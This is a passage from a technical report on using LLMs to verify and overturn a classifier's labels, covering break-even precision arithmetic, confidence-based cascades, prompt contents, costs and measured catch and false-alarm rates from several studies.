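To raise F1, flag precision has to exceed 0.525 when the classifier's F1 is 0.95, and 0.70 when it is 0.60. On the anxiety task, ALEX had an F1 of 0.866, so the required precision was 0.57, and GPT-3.5 exceeded it with an estimated flag precision of a little over 0.70. The required precision was even lower on the COVID task, but GPT-3.5 had few wrong labels to find there, and F1 fell.

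Overturning *diagnosed* labels raises accuracy if more than half of them are wrong, but raising F1 always requires a higher share, so overturning can raise accuracy while lowering F1. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 posts with 60 correct *diagnosed* labels, 40 wrong ones and 40 missed diagnoses, which gives an F1 of 0.60 and an accuracy of 92.0%. A verifier flags 20 of the *diagnosed* labels, 12 of which are wrong. Overturning all 20 raises accuracy to 92.4% and lowers F1 to 0.58.

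The threshold is lower for a verifier that checks the *not diagnosed* labels instead. By the same algebra, overturning those labels raises F1 when *q* > F1/2, which means *q* must exceed 0.30 at an F1 of 0.60. Such a verifier can raise F1 even if most of its flags are false alarms.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, F1 is maximised by labelling a post positive when its probability of being positive is at least half the maximum F1. A positive label should therefore be removed when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 − F1/2, where F1 is that maximum. This is the condition above applied to a single post.

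They also point out the awkward consequence that the right decision on one text depends on the others in the batch. A text with a 10% chance of being positive gets the positive label if it has the highest probability in its batch. The same text gets the negative label in a large batch where every other text has a 50% chance, because the threshold is then about one third. An overturning rule tuned for F1 could likewise need retuning when the mix of posts changes, even if the verifier still judges each post the same way.

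### When some mistakes cost more

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, and F1 weighs mistakes in a way that depends on the batch. People who know how much harm each kind of mistake does in their project can set the threshold for overturning a label directly from that.

Suppose a clinic used the anxiety classifier to choose whom to refer for an assessment, and considered one missed diagnosis as bad as ten needless referrals. Overturning a *diagnosed* label prevents a needless referral if the label was wrong and causes a missed diagnosis if it was right. The clinic should therefore overturn flagged *diagnosed* labels only if more than ten are wrong for every one that is right, which means a flag precision above 91%. Overturning a *not diagnosed* label can prevent a missed diagnosis and risks only a needless referral, so a flag precision above 9% is enough.

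In general, if ruining a right label costs *r* times as much as repairing a wrong one is worth, a two-label system needs

*q* > *r* / (1 + *r*)

and the break-even condition becomes *e*/(1 − *e*) = *r·f*/*s*. For the verifier with *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, the break-even error rate moves from 9.1% to 50% for *diagnosed* labels and to 1% for *not diagnosed* ones. The clinic would probably do best to let this verifier add diagnoses but not remove them, which is the opposite of what ALEX did.

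Jiang and colleagues weighted the loss on diagnosed posts by 2 when training ALEX. If that weight meant that a missed diagnosis was twice as bad as a wrongly added one, overturning *diagnosed* labels would be worthwhile only if flag precision were above 67%. The estimated precision on the anxiety task is only just above that.

Zhang writes the same trade-off as a utility formula, with one weight for the harm of changing a right answer to a wrong one and another for the extra computation. Zhang's experiments set the harm weight to 1 and the computation weight to 0, so they measure accuracy alone. The extra computation can matter even when accuracy rises, since at a gain of 2.15 points the system makes about 47 checks for each additional correct label.

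### The same arithmetic in research on self-correction

Researchers who study self-correction, where an LLM revises its own answers, have derived the same formula. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, split the process into keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones. Their "confidence level" CL is the chance that a right answer stays right, and their "critique score" CS is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Accuracy after revision is then

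Acc₂ = Acc₁·CL + (1 − Acc₁)·CS

In this report's notation, CL is 1 − *f* and CS is *s·c*. Subtracting Acc₁ from both sides gives the net-gain formula. CS requires both finding an error and fixing it, so it equals the catch rate only when there are two possible answers.

Their measurements show how much starting accuracy matters. On a set of school maths problems, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, even though GPT-4 Turbo kept more of its right answers (96.8% against 91.7%). Llama corrected a larger share of its errors (44.9% against 23.9%), but it also had over four times as many to correct. A model that started at GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy but kept right answers and corrected errors at Llama's rates would have dropped to about 89%.

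Yang and colleagues also tried rewording the prompt, but improving one rate usually worsened the other. On BoolQ, a prompt that stressed confidence raised the share of right answers that Llama3-8B kept from 86.0% to 96.1%, but cut the share of wrong answers it repaired from 29.8% to 8.9%. The implied break-even error rate fell only from 32% to 30%. A prompt that stressed criticism raised it to 42%. ALEX's instruction to accept most uncertain labels involves the same trade-off. It makes overturning raise accuracy on better classifiers only if it cuts false alarms by a larger proportion than it cuts catches.

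*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model keeps revising its answers at constant rates, accuracy converges to CS/(1 − CL + CS), wherever it starts. For two labels this is *s*/(*s* + *f*), the break-even accuracy. Repeated revision by the verifier in the first table would therefore move every classifier's accuracy towards 90.9%, even if it started higher. In experiments with eight models over five rounds of revision, accuracy closely followed the predicted curves, and changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy.

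Studies disagree on whether self-correction helps overall, and differences in starting accuracy and task may explain some of this. In Zhang's tests, always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ but in only 10 of 28 on maths problems. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that self-correction improved results on every benchmark when they were pooled across models. Gemini Pro, which was already strong, improved less than weaker models on two hard benchmarks, as expected for a model with fewer errors to fix.

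### Why the rates may not carry over to a better classifier

The first table holds *s* and *f* fixed as the classifier improves. This keeps the arithmetic clear but probably makes the verifier look better than it is, because a better classifier makes different errors.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well LLMs judge other LLMs' solutions to problems. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. They compared the models on problems that each had got wrong at least once, so harder problems don't explain the drop. Their explanation is that weaker models contradict themselves and make other visible mistakes, while stronger models reach wrong answers through consistent reasoning. Verifiers were slightly more likely to accept right answers from stronger models, which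 offsets a little of the loss.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) provides related but weaker evidence. It reports that two less accurate models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a more accurate one, and attributes this to "deeper" errors in stronger models. But each model was checking itself, so the difference could also come from how well each one checks.

A classifier's label comes without any reasoning, so it can't contain a visible slip of the kind Zhou and colleagues describe. The drop could therefore be smaller for labels than for maths solutions, but it could still happen if better training removes the easy errors first.

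Suppose the weaker classifier in the first table makes 50 of its 130 errors on clear-cut posts and 80 on borderline posts like "I've been told I may have social anxiety". If the verifier catches 90% of the clear-cut errors and 25% of the borderline ones, it catches 65 in total, or half. Now suppose better training removes all 50 clear-cut errors and 50 of the borderline ones. The remaining 30 are all borderline, so the catch rate falls from 50% to 25%.

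The false-alarm rate may rise as well. Suppose the verifier labels each post itself and ignores the label it is shown. It was wrong on 75% of those borderline posts before, so it will now reject 75% of the 50 borderline labels that the better classifier gets right, along with 10% of the 50 clear-cut ones. False alarms rise from 43.5 to 86 per 1,000 posts, and the system loses 7.85 percentage points of accuracy instead of 3.35. Accuracy after overturning is 89.15% with either classifier, because a verifier that ignores the classifier's labels replaces them with its own. Real verifiers probably fall between this case and the fixed rates in the table, since the label they see can influence them.

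Rates can also shift when the classifier stays the same. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) measured how often one LLM's worked solutions corrected another's wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and how often they turned its right answers wrong. Rates measured on a mix of difficulties predicted accuracy on new problems from the same mix with an average error of 0.8 points. When the new problems were all of one difficulty, the error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each difficulty cut it to 3.8. A labelling project could have the same problem if it measured its verifier on a typical month of posts and the next month had many more borderline ones.

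Han (2026) concludes in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that a verifier's error rates must be measured on the mistakes of the system it will check, not on artificial mistakes or another model's. For a classifier, this means measuring *s* and *f* again after each retraining.

Han's analysis also applies to checking each label twice and overturning it only if the verifier rejects it both times. If the two verdicts were independent, *s* would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and *f* from 0.05 to 0.0025. The break-even error rate would drop from 9.1% to 1%, and even the classifier with 3% errors would gain half a percentage point of accuracy. But the same LLM tends to make the same mistake twice, and if it always repeated its verdict, the second check would have no effect.

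Han calculates the size of this effect for systems that keep an answer only if every check accepts it. In one example, half of the answers are right at the start and each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks are independent, 99.8% of the answers that pass five checks are right. If verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, the figure falls to 95.3%, because the wrong answers that pass the early checks are mostly ones the verifier accepts every time.

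## Which labels should the verifier check, and what should it be shown?

Overturning pays only where errors are common enough, so it matters which labels the verifier checks. ALEX chose them by predicted class. Most later systems use classifier confidence instead: the software keeps any label above a threshold and sends the rest to the LLM. Engineers call this a cascade. It changes accuracy by

share of labels sent × (accuracy on those labels afterwards − accuracy on them before)

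so the LLM can be worse than the classifier overall, as long as it does better on the labels it receives.

The developer also has to decide what to put in the prompt besides the text and the rules. The prompt can also include the classifier's label, its confidence, its runner-up labels and past cases with known answers. Each of these adds tokens, and some can mislead the LLM.

### Sending only low-confidence labels

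Ma and colleagues tested a cascade called filter-then-rerank in 2023. Their tasks came from information extraction, where a system finds names, relations or events in sentences and gives each one a type. The procedure has four steps:

1. A fine-tuned model computes a probability for every type.
2. If its confidence is above a threshold tuned on validation data, the model's choice stands.
3. Otherwise, the three likeliest types become the options in a multiple-choice question, along with "none" if it isn't already there.
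4. The LLM sees four worked examples, writes a short analysis and picks an option.

In one example, the phrase is "The New Yorker", in a sentence about a journalist covering an election for it. The options are a broadcast programme, a kind of written art, a media organisation and none of these. The LLM identifies The New Yorker as a magazine known for its journalism and picks the media organisation.

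When Ma and colleagues grouped items by confidence, the LLM raised F1 on the low-confidence items and lowered it on the high-confidence ones. They attribute this to the easy items, most of which belong to no type. In ACE05, a dataset of events, items with no type outnumber the others by 44 to 1 where confidence is above 0.9, but only by 1.4 to 1 where it is below 0.6. The LLMs tended to find events that weren't there, much as GPT-3.5 in ALEX tended to treat posts as positive.

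The tuned thresholds sent between 0.5% and 10% of items to the LLM. With GPT-4, F1 on those items rose by 9 to 27 points. With InstructGPT, an older model, F1 over whole datasets rose by 2.4 points on average.

On FewNERD, a dataset of named entities, InstructGPT lowered F1 on the items it received from 31.4 to 28.3, yet raised F1 on the whole dataset. The F1 rule from the previous section may explain this. InstructGPT mainly removed false positives, and removing labels raises F1 only if the share of them that are wrong exceeds 1 − F1/2. That threshold is 84% for the items InstructGPT received but only about 69% for the whole dataset. If between 69% and 84% of its removals were correct, they would lower F1 on those items and raise it on the whole dataset.

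Ma and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the system with GPT-4. In the table, each row below the full system removes one more component.

| System | FewNERD (entities) | TACREV (relations) | ACE05 (events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models alone | 62.6 | 74.1 | 66.5 |
| Full system | 63.6 | 75.9 | 67.8 |
| No explanations in the examples | 63.2 | 75.4 | 67.2 |
| No examples | 63.0 | 74.9 | 66.6 |
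| No shortlist (every type is an option) | 62.4 | 73.8 | 66.5 |
| No threshold (every item goes to the LLM) | 12.5 | 59.9 | 5.4 |

The last row shows a collapse when GPT-4 was given unfiltered items, but the examples and the shortlist had already been removed from its prompt. The full prompt might have done much better on those items, so the collapse isn't strong evidence for a threshold. The drop is smallest on TACREV, where "none" is about as common among easy items as among hard ones, which supports Ma and colleagues' explanation.

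A newer system shows a milder version of the same effect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and switches to an LLM when the probe's score falls within a band around its decision threshold. Widening the band lowered the error rate up to a point and then raised it. The error bars of most settings overlap, so the best width is uncertain.

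### What classifier confidence misses

Ma and colleagues note that their method assumes a calibrated classifier, meaning that 80% of the labels with a confidence of 0.8 are right. A threshold tuned on labelled data doesn't require calibration. If a classifier overstates all its confidences but keeps them in the same order, the tuned threshold moves up with them and the same labels go to the LLM. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) found in *TypedBench* that Jev, the commercial decision model, was underconfident on every question in their main calibration test. Its confidence still separated its correct answers from its errors at least as well as that of any other model they compared.

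Calibration matters more when a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to different accuracy for different labels. *AutoRelAnnotator* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Walmart, where a cascade of three fine-tuned models grades how well products match search queries on a five-point scale. The models were overconfident on the top and bottom grades and underconfident on the middle ones. Recalibrating confidence separately for each grade raised the cascade's accuracy from 88.2% to 89.1%, while a single correction for all grades raised it only to 88.5%. The separate corrections had worse calibration error on average, so choosing by that measure would have meant picking the less accurate method. Walmart refits the corrections every quarter because old ones reduce accuracy in ways that are easy to miss.

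A confidence threshold can't catch errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. Walmart's first model, a DeBERTa, makes the final decision on 74.5% of the pairs, and 91.2% of those grades are right. About 6.6 of every 100 pairs therefore get a wrong grade that neither of the other models checks. These are roughly half of the DeBERTa's errors and about 60% of the errors left in the system. The threshold still helps the later models find errors, because the DeBERTa is wrong on about 23% of the pairs it passes on, compared with 12.5% of all pairs.

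The classifier labels the invented post, "I've been told I may have social anxiety", with a confidence of 0.71, so a threshold of 0.8 would send it to the LLM. If the training data had contained dozens of similar posts with the wrong label, the classifier's confidence might have been 0.97, and the error would have stayed because the LLM would not have checked the post.

Ambiguous texts don't always get low confidence either. Sharma and colleagues removed the line in support tickets that distinguished two priority levels, so that both fitted equally well. Jev still gave its preferred level an average probability of 0.89.

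Sung and Rana (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, paired small and large LLMs from three model families and measured how well the small model's confidence identifies the items that the larger one would correct. Given one item that the larger model would correct and one that it wouldn't, the small model was less confident on the first about 71% of the time in topic classification and 61% in reading comprehension, compared with 50% by chance. Sending the larger model the least confident half of the items still beat sending it a random half, by 2.5 to 5.6 points in topic classification.

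The share of items their cascade sent to the larger model also differed between languages by as much as 30 percentage points. Giving each language the same quota removed the gap with little loss of accuracy. A project that labels posts in several languages could do the same, although equal quotas make less sense if the classifier is much worse in one of them.

Rodrigues and Vas suggest that voice assistants should use the LLM when speech recognition is unreliable, as well as when the classifier's confidence is low. When the noise was as loud as the speech, their LLM was 12.5 points more accurate than the fine-tuned classifier.

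### What recent cascades cost

A cascade costs as much as running the classifier on every text, plus one LLM call for each text sent to the LLM. *When to Call an LLM* (Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracy and cost for a cascade that recognises emotions in conversations. The classifier is a group of decision-tree models that takes sentence embeddings (lists of numbers representing the text) as input, and it costs $10 per million utterances. GPT-4o-mini labels the low-confidence utterances without seeing the classifier's label.

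| Dataset | Sent to the LLM | F1, classifier | F1, LLM | F1, cascade | Cost per million, LLM | Cost per million, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 18.8% | 59.5 | 53.6 | 62.0 | $170 | $82 |
| MELD | 40.9% | 56.1 | 63.1 | 64.3 | $99 | $61 |
| CMU-MOSI | 58.6% | 72.5 | 81.4 | 82.4 | $138 | $85 |

On IEMOCAP, the LLM is about six points worse than the classifier overall, yet using it on a fifth of the utterances raises F1 by 2.5 points. The table's gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Udayagiri and colleagues picked the best of 21 thresholds using the test data. On CMU-MOSI, the one-point lead over the LLM alone could easily be chance. The cost listed for IEMOCAP also looks too high, since $10 plus 18.8% of $170 is $42.

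The largest of these savings is only $88 per million utterances. Walmart pays 50 cents for one human annotation, so $88 would buy 176 labels, and tuning a threshold could easily take more than that. With short texts and a cheap LLM, cost alone is a weak reason to build a cascade, so it has to be faster or more accurate to be worth building. A cascade can save more when the LLM is large. At the highest price Valdes Gonzalez estimated, $2,702 per million requests, sending the LLM only a fifth of the requests would save over $2,100 per million.

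Ma and colleagues cut cost and running time by 80% to 90% compared with having the LLM do the whole task, partly because their multiple-choice prompts were shorter. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), cascades from small to large LLMs cut the cost of scoring student work by 49% to 81%. Savings shrink when the second model isn't much more expensive than the first. In the photo-search cascade in *UCCI* (2026), the larger model costs about three times as much as the smaller one, so the cascade is cheaper than using the larger model for every query only if it sends fewer than two-thirds of queries to that model.

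Savings also shrink when each text has several labels. If each text has five labels, and each label independently has a 20% chance of falling below the threshold, 67% of texts (1 − 0.8⁵) will need at least one LLM call.

Sending labels to a verifier can't raise accuracy by more than the share of labels sent, which gives a quick check on published figures for cascades. *Operationalizing Document AI* (2026) reports that a page classifier went from 92% to 96% accuracy by sending 4% of pages to a Claude Sonnet model, at about a tenth of the cost of sending them all. That gain would require the classifier to be wrong on every page it sent and Claude to be right on every one. Sending 4% of pages should also cost about 1/25 as much as sending them all. Both figures would be easier to believe if the system had sent about 10% of pages.

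The models' overall accuracies are also a poor guide to a cascade's accuracy, because the texts sent to the second model are harder than average. *UCCI* instead runs the whole cascade on labelled queries and scores its outputs.

A prompted LLM isn't always the best second model. GPT-4 got 68.2% of Walmart's grades right and Claude 3 got 70.1%. Walmart's DeBERTa was right on about 77% of the pairs it passed to the next model, so sending those to GPT-4 would almost certainly have lowered accuracy. Newer LLMs might do better, but Walmart had 1.2 million labelled pairs and could fine-tune larger models instead. Its cascade was as accurate as the largest of its three models alone, at half the cost.

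Duesterwald, Arora and Cardie (2025), in *CornellNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, reversed the order by having GPT-4 judge every numerical claim first and rate its own confidence from 1 to 5. A fine-tuned Llama 2 took over whenever the rating was below 5. This saves no LLM calls, so it makes sense only if it improves accuracy, and they describe their results as moderate.

### Showing the classifier's label and confidence

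Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models*, instead sent every label to GPT-3.5, along with the classifier's confidence. Their method, SuperICL, puts 32 training examples in the prompt, each with a fine-tuned RoBERTa's label, its confidence and the gold label. The new text follows with RoBERTa's label and confidence, and GPT-3.5 fills in the final label. In principle, GPT-3.5 can learn from the examples that RoBERTa is often wrong when its confidence is 0.51 and rarely wrong when it is 0.98.

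The table shows accuracy on three tasks when GPT-3.5 was given different parts of this prompt. The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The SST-2 task is to decide whether a phrase from a film review is positive, and the MRPC task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| What GPT-3.5 saw | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
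| Nothing (RoBERTa alone) | 88.68 | 96.44 | 83.09 |
| Ordinary examples, nothing from RoBERTa | 80.80 | 91.39 | 60.05 |
| RoBERTa's output for the examples only | 81.23 | 92.43 | 65.69 |
| RoBERTa's label for the new text, no examples | 88.84 | 96.44 | 83.58 |
| The same, plus its confidence | 88.89 | 96.44 | 83.59 |
| Examples and labels, no confidence | 88.75 | 96.67 | 83.09 |
| Everything | 89.31 | 96.79 | 86.03 |

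Nearly all of the improvement over GPT-3.5 alone came from including RoBERTa's label for the new text, mostly because GPT-3.5 copied that label. On MRPC, the examples and the confidence scores helped only when used together. This makes sense because a confidence of 0.82 is hard for an LLM to interpret without evidence of how often this classifier is right at that confidence.

GPT-3.5 changed 12.5% of RoBERTa's labels on MRPC, and 64.7% of those changes were correct. With two labels, this should raise accuracy by about 3.7 points, reasonably close to the reported gain of 2.9 points.

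The statistics for the other two tasks are inconsistent. GPT-3.5 reportedly overturned 0.22% of the MNLI labels, which could raise accuracy by at most 0.22 points, but the reported gain is 0.63. On SST-2, it overturned 0.23% of the labels, or two of the 872 test phrases, yet three more phrases ended up with the right label. The override rates and the gains may come from runs with different examples. Xu and colleagues tried five sets of examples, and the set behind their main results gave the largest gain on both tasks. The other four raised accuracy by only 0.12 points on SST-2 and by 0.10 to 0.49 on MNLI. The gain on MRPC was at least 1.2 points with every set, so it is the only one of the three that looks reliable.

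SuperICL helped less when the classifier was more accurate. When Xu and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with DeBERTa, which labeled 90.4% of MRPC correctly, the gain on that dataset fell from 2.9 points to 0.5. SuperICL could also lower accuracy where the LLM was weak. In a multilingual version of MNLI, it raised accuracy in 14 of 15 languages but lowered it from 63.6% to 57.9% in Urdu, where GPT-3.5 alone scored only 51.2%.

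SuperICL did worst when the classifier itself was unreliable. Xu and colleagues tested it on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool models like RoBERTa. RoBERTa got 30.8% right, slightly below random guessing among three labels. SuperICL got 47.4%, while GPT-3.5 alone got 54.7%. Seeing the classifier's labels therefore lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by about seven points, an example of anchoring on a shown label. The prompt probably made this worse, because its examples came from MNLI, where RoBERTa is usually right. A labelling project could have the same problem if the incoming posts changed but the prompt kept its old examples.

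### Showing similar cases

A second problem is that SuperICL's examples come from RoBERTa's training data. A classifier is usually more accurate and more confident on texts it was trained on, so the LLM may overestimate RoBERTa's reliability on new texts.

*Harnessing Large Language Models as Post-hoc Correctors* (Zhong, Zhou and Mottin, 2024) avoids this by using cases from the validation set. Its system, LLMCorr, stores each case with the classifier's prediction and the true label. For a new item, it retrieves the most similar cases and shows them to the LLM along with the classifier's prediction for that item. For the invented post, LLMCorr might show the LLM four earlier "I've been told" posts that the classifier had labelled *diagnosed*, three of them incorrectly.

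Most of the tests used molecules, but two used text. GPT-3.5 raised a DeBERTa classifier's accuracy from 72.3% to 74.2% on the sentiment of tweets and from 76.3% to 79.9% on the topics of academic papers. With ten examples and no classifier output, GPT-3.5 scored only 64.0% on the tweets and 71.2% on the papers.

The choice of cases to show the verifier made a large difference. In a test on predicting how well molecules dissolve in water, the original model's typical error was 0.98. Showing GPT-3.5 the most similar cases reduced the error to 0.91, but showing it random cases increased the error to 1.11. SuperICL picked its examples at random, so it might have done better with similar ones.

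Weaker models gained more, as expected from the base-rate effect. In predicting which molecules block a certain enzyme, the weakest model's score rose from 0.616 to 0.692 and the strongest model's from 0.809 to 0.814, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

GPT-4 was generally a worse corrector than GPT-3.5. For one model that predicted a chemical energy, GPT-3.5 cut the typical error from 2.5 to 2.2, while GPT-4 raised it to 3.6. Zhong and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training on human feedback caused this, but they didn't test it. The result is weak evidence about the LLMs of 2026, but it shows that a stronger LLM still needs testing in this role.

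Zhong and colleagues also tried a second check. When GPT-3.5 reversed the classifier's label, another prompt pointed out the disagreement, gave the classifier's scores on past data and asked GPT-3.5 to examine its reasoning. The effect was uncertain across the six molecule datasets. They think the second prompt made GPT-3.5 hesitant, which would prevent some good corrections along with the bad ones.

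### What a stronger LLM still needs to see

In these older studies, the LLM was much less accurate than the classifier, so it had a lot to gain from seeing the classifier's label. A strong LLM has less to gain. *LuthorSQL* (2026) describes a small model that turns questions into database queries and passes difficult questions to Claude Opus 5.5. Showing Opus the small model's eight best candidate queries raised the cost of each of those questions from $0.0122 to $0.0223 and did not improve accuracy. The combined system cost 18% more than using Opus for every question and was less accurate, at 84.2% against 86.5%. The next version sent Opus only the question.

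Writing database queries differs from choosing a label, so a shortlist may still be useful when there are 250 possible intents. But even in the tests by Ma and colleagues, the shortlist added only 0.1 to 1.1 points of F1. A shortlist also prevents the LLM from choosing any label the classifier left out.

A strong LLM probably gains more from information it can't work out itself. The clearest example is the annotators' unwritten conventions, which similar posts with their gold labels can show directly. Facts about the text that the classifier never saw can also help.

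In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested giving an LLM fresh evidence to check alerts from a scanner that looks for security holes in websites. The scanner groups its findings into alerts, so an LLM that judges a whole alert has to keep or reject all its findings together, even if some are real and others false. Sun and colleagues instead had the LLM judge each finding separately. Their software repeated the original request to the website and showed the LLM the response, with guidance on where to look for signs of an attack.

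The published rates imply that the scanner produced 70 real findings and 21 false ones. When the LLM judged whole alerts, it removed 9 of the false findings and 25 of the real ones. When it judged each finding on fresh evidence, it removed 10 false findings and 16 real ones. The second method was clearly better, but it still removed more real findings than false ones.

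## How often do LLM verifiers miss wrong labels or reject right ones?

Most LLM verifiers that researchers have measured accept nearly all of the right labels, but also half or more of the wrong ones. The exceptions are mainly LLMs that check code or citations. Two models given the same prompt can differ more than tenfold in how many right answers they reject.

### A support-chat classifier with 250 intents

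Tsymbalov ran the most direct test, using the company classifier that sorts customer requests into about 250 intents. Highly paid experts judged 18,000 of its labels right or wrong, and their answers served as the gold standard. The company's ordinary annotators and two open LLMs then made the same yes/no judgements. The LLM prompts included the customer's message, a description of the predicted intent, and examples that did and didn't fit it.

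Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step before it answered, rejected only 46% of the wrong labels, while ordinary annotators rejected 83%. However, the annotators also rejected 21.7% of the right labels, compared with 2.6% for Llama.

Tsymbalov doesn't state how often the classifier was wrong, but Llama's results imply a figure. Its verdicts matched the experts' 87.1% of the time, so if *e* is the share of wrong labels,

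0.974(1 − *e*) + 0.46*e* = 0.871

which makes *e* about 20%. That is a high error rate, and it gave Llama plenty to find. Its flag precision was 82%.

In a two-label task, flipping the labels rejected by a verifier with Llama's rates would improve accuracy only if the classifier's error rate were above about 5%. At a 20% error rate, it would add about 7 points of accuracy. With the annotators' rates, the threshold is about 21%, so flipping the labels they reject would slightly lower accuracy at a 20% error rate, even though they catch nearly twice as many errors as Llama.

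With 250 intents, the software also has to find a good replacement for each label it rejects. If 82% of the flagged labels are actually wrong, replacing them all improves accuracy only if the replacement is right for more than 22% of those wrong labels. When Llama had to pick from the classifier's top five intents, 41% of the answers it gave matched the experts'. It would probably do worse on requests where the classifier's first choice is wrong, so it may or may not exceed 22%.

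### What retrieval, fine-tuning and thresholds changed

Tsymbalov tried to improve the verifiers in four ways:

- Retrieval: software finds 25 company documents related to the customer's message, and a second model picks the best five for the prompt.
- Fine-tuning on reasoning: Qwen2.5 32B trains on about 8,000 checks with reasoning written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Tsymbalov kept only reasoning that had led to the right verdict.
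- Thresholds: a person takes over if the probability of the LLM's single-token answer is too low.
- An ensemble: the software averages the probabilities from Llama and the fine-tuned Qwen, both with retrieval, and then applies a threshold.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates. If a verifier skipped some labels, its rates cover only the labels it judged.

| Verifier | Labels answered | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Implied share of wrong labels | Break-even error rate, two labels |
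|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary annotators | 100% | 83.0% | 21.7% | 40% | 21% |
| Llama, with reasoning | 100% | 46.0% | 2.6% | 20% | 5% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 100% | 63.1% | 12.7% | 28% | 17% |
| The same, plus retrieval | 100% | 83.9% | 24.1% | 39% | 22% |
| The same, plus fine-tuning | 100% | 86.8% | 24.4% | 40% | 22% |
| Llama, threshold | 57% | 86.2% | 26.1% | 39% | 23% |
| Qwen, threshold | 54% | 85.6% | 14.8% | 27% | 15% |
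| Qwen, threshold, retrieval | 59% | 58.2% | 2.9% | 21% | 5% |
| The same, plus fine-tuning | 63% | 88.7% | 18.7% | 41% | 17% |
| Ensemble | 65% | 84.2% | 17.3% | 41% | 17% |
| Annotators, same labels as the ensemble | 65% | 83.6% | 19.5% | 40% | 19% |

The implied share of wrong labels ranges from 20% to 40% across the rows that cover the whole benchmark. It should be the same in all of them, since putting documents in a prompt can't change how many labels are wrong. The threshold row for Llama is even harder to explain. If Llama answered 57% of 18,000 labels and 39% of those were wrong, that subset contained about 4,000 wrong labels, but Llama's results without a threshold imply only about 3,600 in the entire benchmark. Tsymbalov doesn't explain the discrepancy. The rows may come from different samples, in which case much of the apparent effect of retrieval and thresholds could be due to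 differences between the samples.

This also affects the comparison between Llama and the annotators, whose rows imply error rates of 20% and 40%. The safest comparisons are between rows with similar error rates. Fine-tuning raised the catch rate of Qwen with retrieval by about 3 points and barely changed its false alarms. On the same labels, the ensemble caught about the same share of errors as the annotators and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

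On that basis, Tsymbalov concludes that the company could automate 65% of its yes/no verdicts and leave the rest to people. The remaining labels are harder for annotators, who matched the experts on 81.7% of the labels that the ensemble answered but on 80.2% overall, which implies about 77% on the rest. Combining the ensemble's answers with the annotators' would give about 81%, one point more than annotators alone. The larger gain is in speed, since an annotator took 6.8 seconds per yes/no check on average, while the ensemble took 0.85 seconds even for the harder task of choosing among five intents.

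Tsymbalov set the thresholds so that the LLMs would beat the annotators on the study's measures. That goal is sensible for replacing annotators but poor for overturning labels. By the break-even rates in the table, the ensemble would be worse at overturning labels than plain Llama, which has a catch rate of 46%.

### Which errors do more harm to a retrained classifier

The company also uses these verdicts to build training data for the next version of the classifier. A missed error adds a mislabelled example to that data, and a false alarm removes a correctly labelled one. Tsymbalov simulated the two kinds of mistake separately.

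He imitated missed errors by giving a growing share of the training examples the label of the most similar intent. The retrained classifier's accuracy declined gradually until about 70% of the labels had changed, then fell quickly. He imitated false alarms by deleting examples, and accuracy fell faster. He suspects that deletion hurts most for intents with few examples to begin with. Changing labels to "unknown" instead of deleting the examples was no better, because past a certain share the classifier labeled everything "unknown".

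If these results hold for real verifiers, false alarms do more harm than missed errors, and the company should prefer a lenient verifier. But the simulated errors were fairly mild, since some messages fit both the original intent and the similar one. The deletions also don't imitate a verifier that misreads one intent's description and rejects most of that intent's examples. A better test would be to train one classifier on LLM-checked data and another on human-checked data, which Tsymbalov lists as future work.

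### Fourteen LLMs judging programming feedback

Llama's catch rate of 46% is high compared with the rates that *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports for a different task. LLMs wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Experts marked each piece of feedback from six of the LLMs as valid or invalid, and 14 LLMs then judged the same pieces. Of the 5,973 pieces, 453 (7.6%) were invalid.

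Most of the 14 verifiers accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also the largest share of valid feedback, 16.2%. At these rates, only about a fifth of the items it rejected would be invalid. For a verifier that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback, the fraction would be about a third, so discarding everything either verifier rejected would remove more valid feedback than invalid.

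Judging feedback is harder than judging a label in some ways, because the LLM has to work out what the student intended, what the program does and whether the suggested fix would help. Jain and colleagues' prompt asked for that analysis step by step and included a worked example, so a minimal prompt doesn't explain the low catch rates. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current ones might do better.

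### Disputed labels in a grammar test

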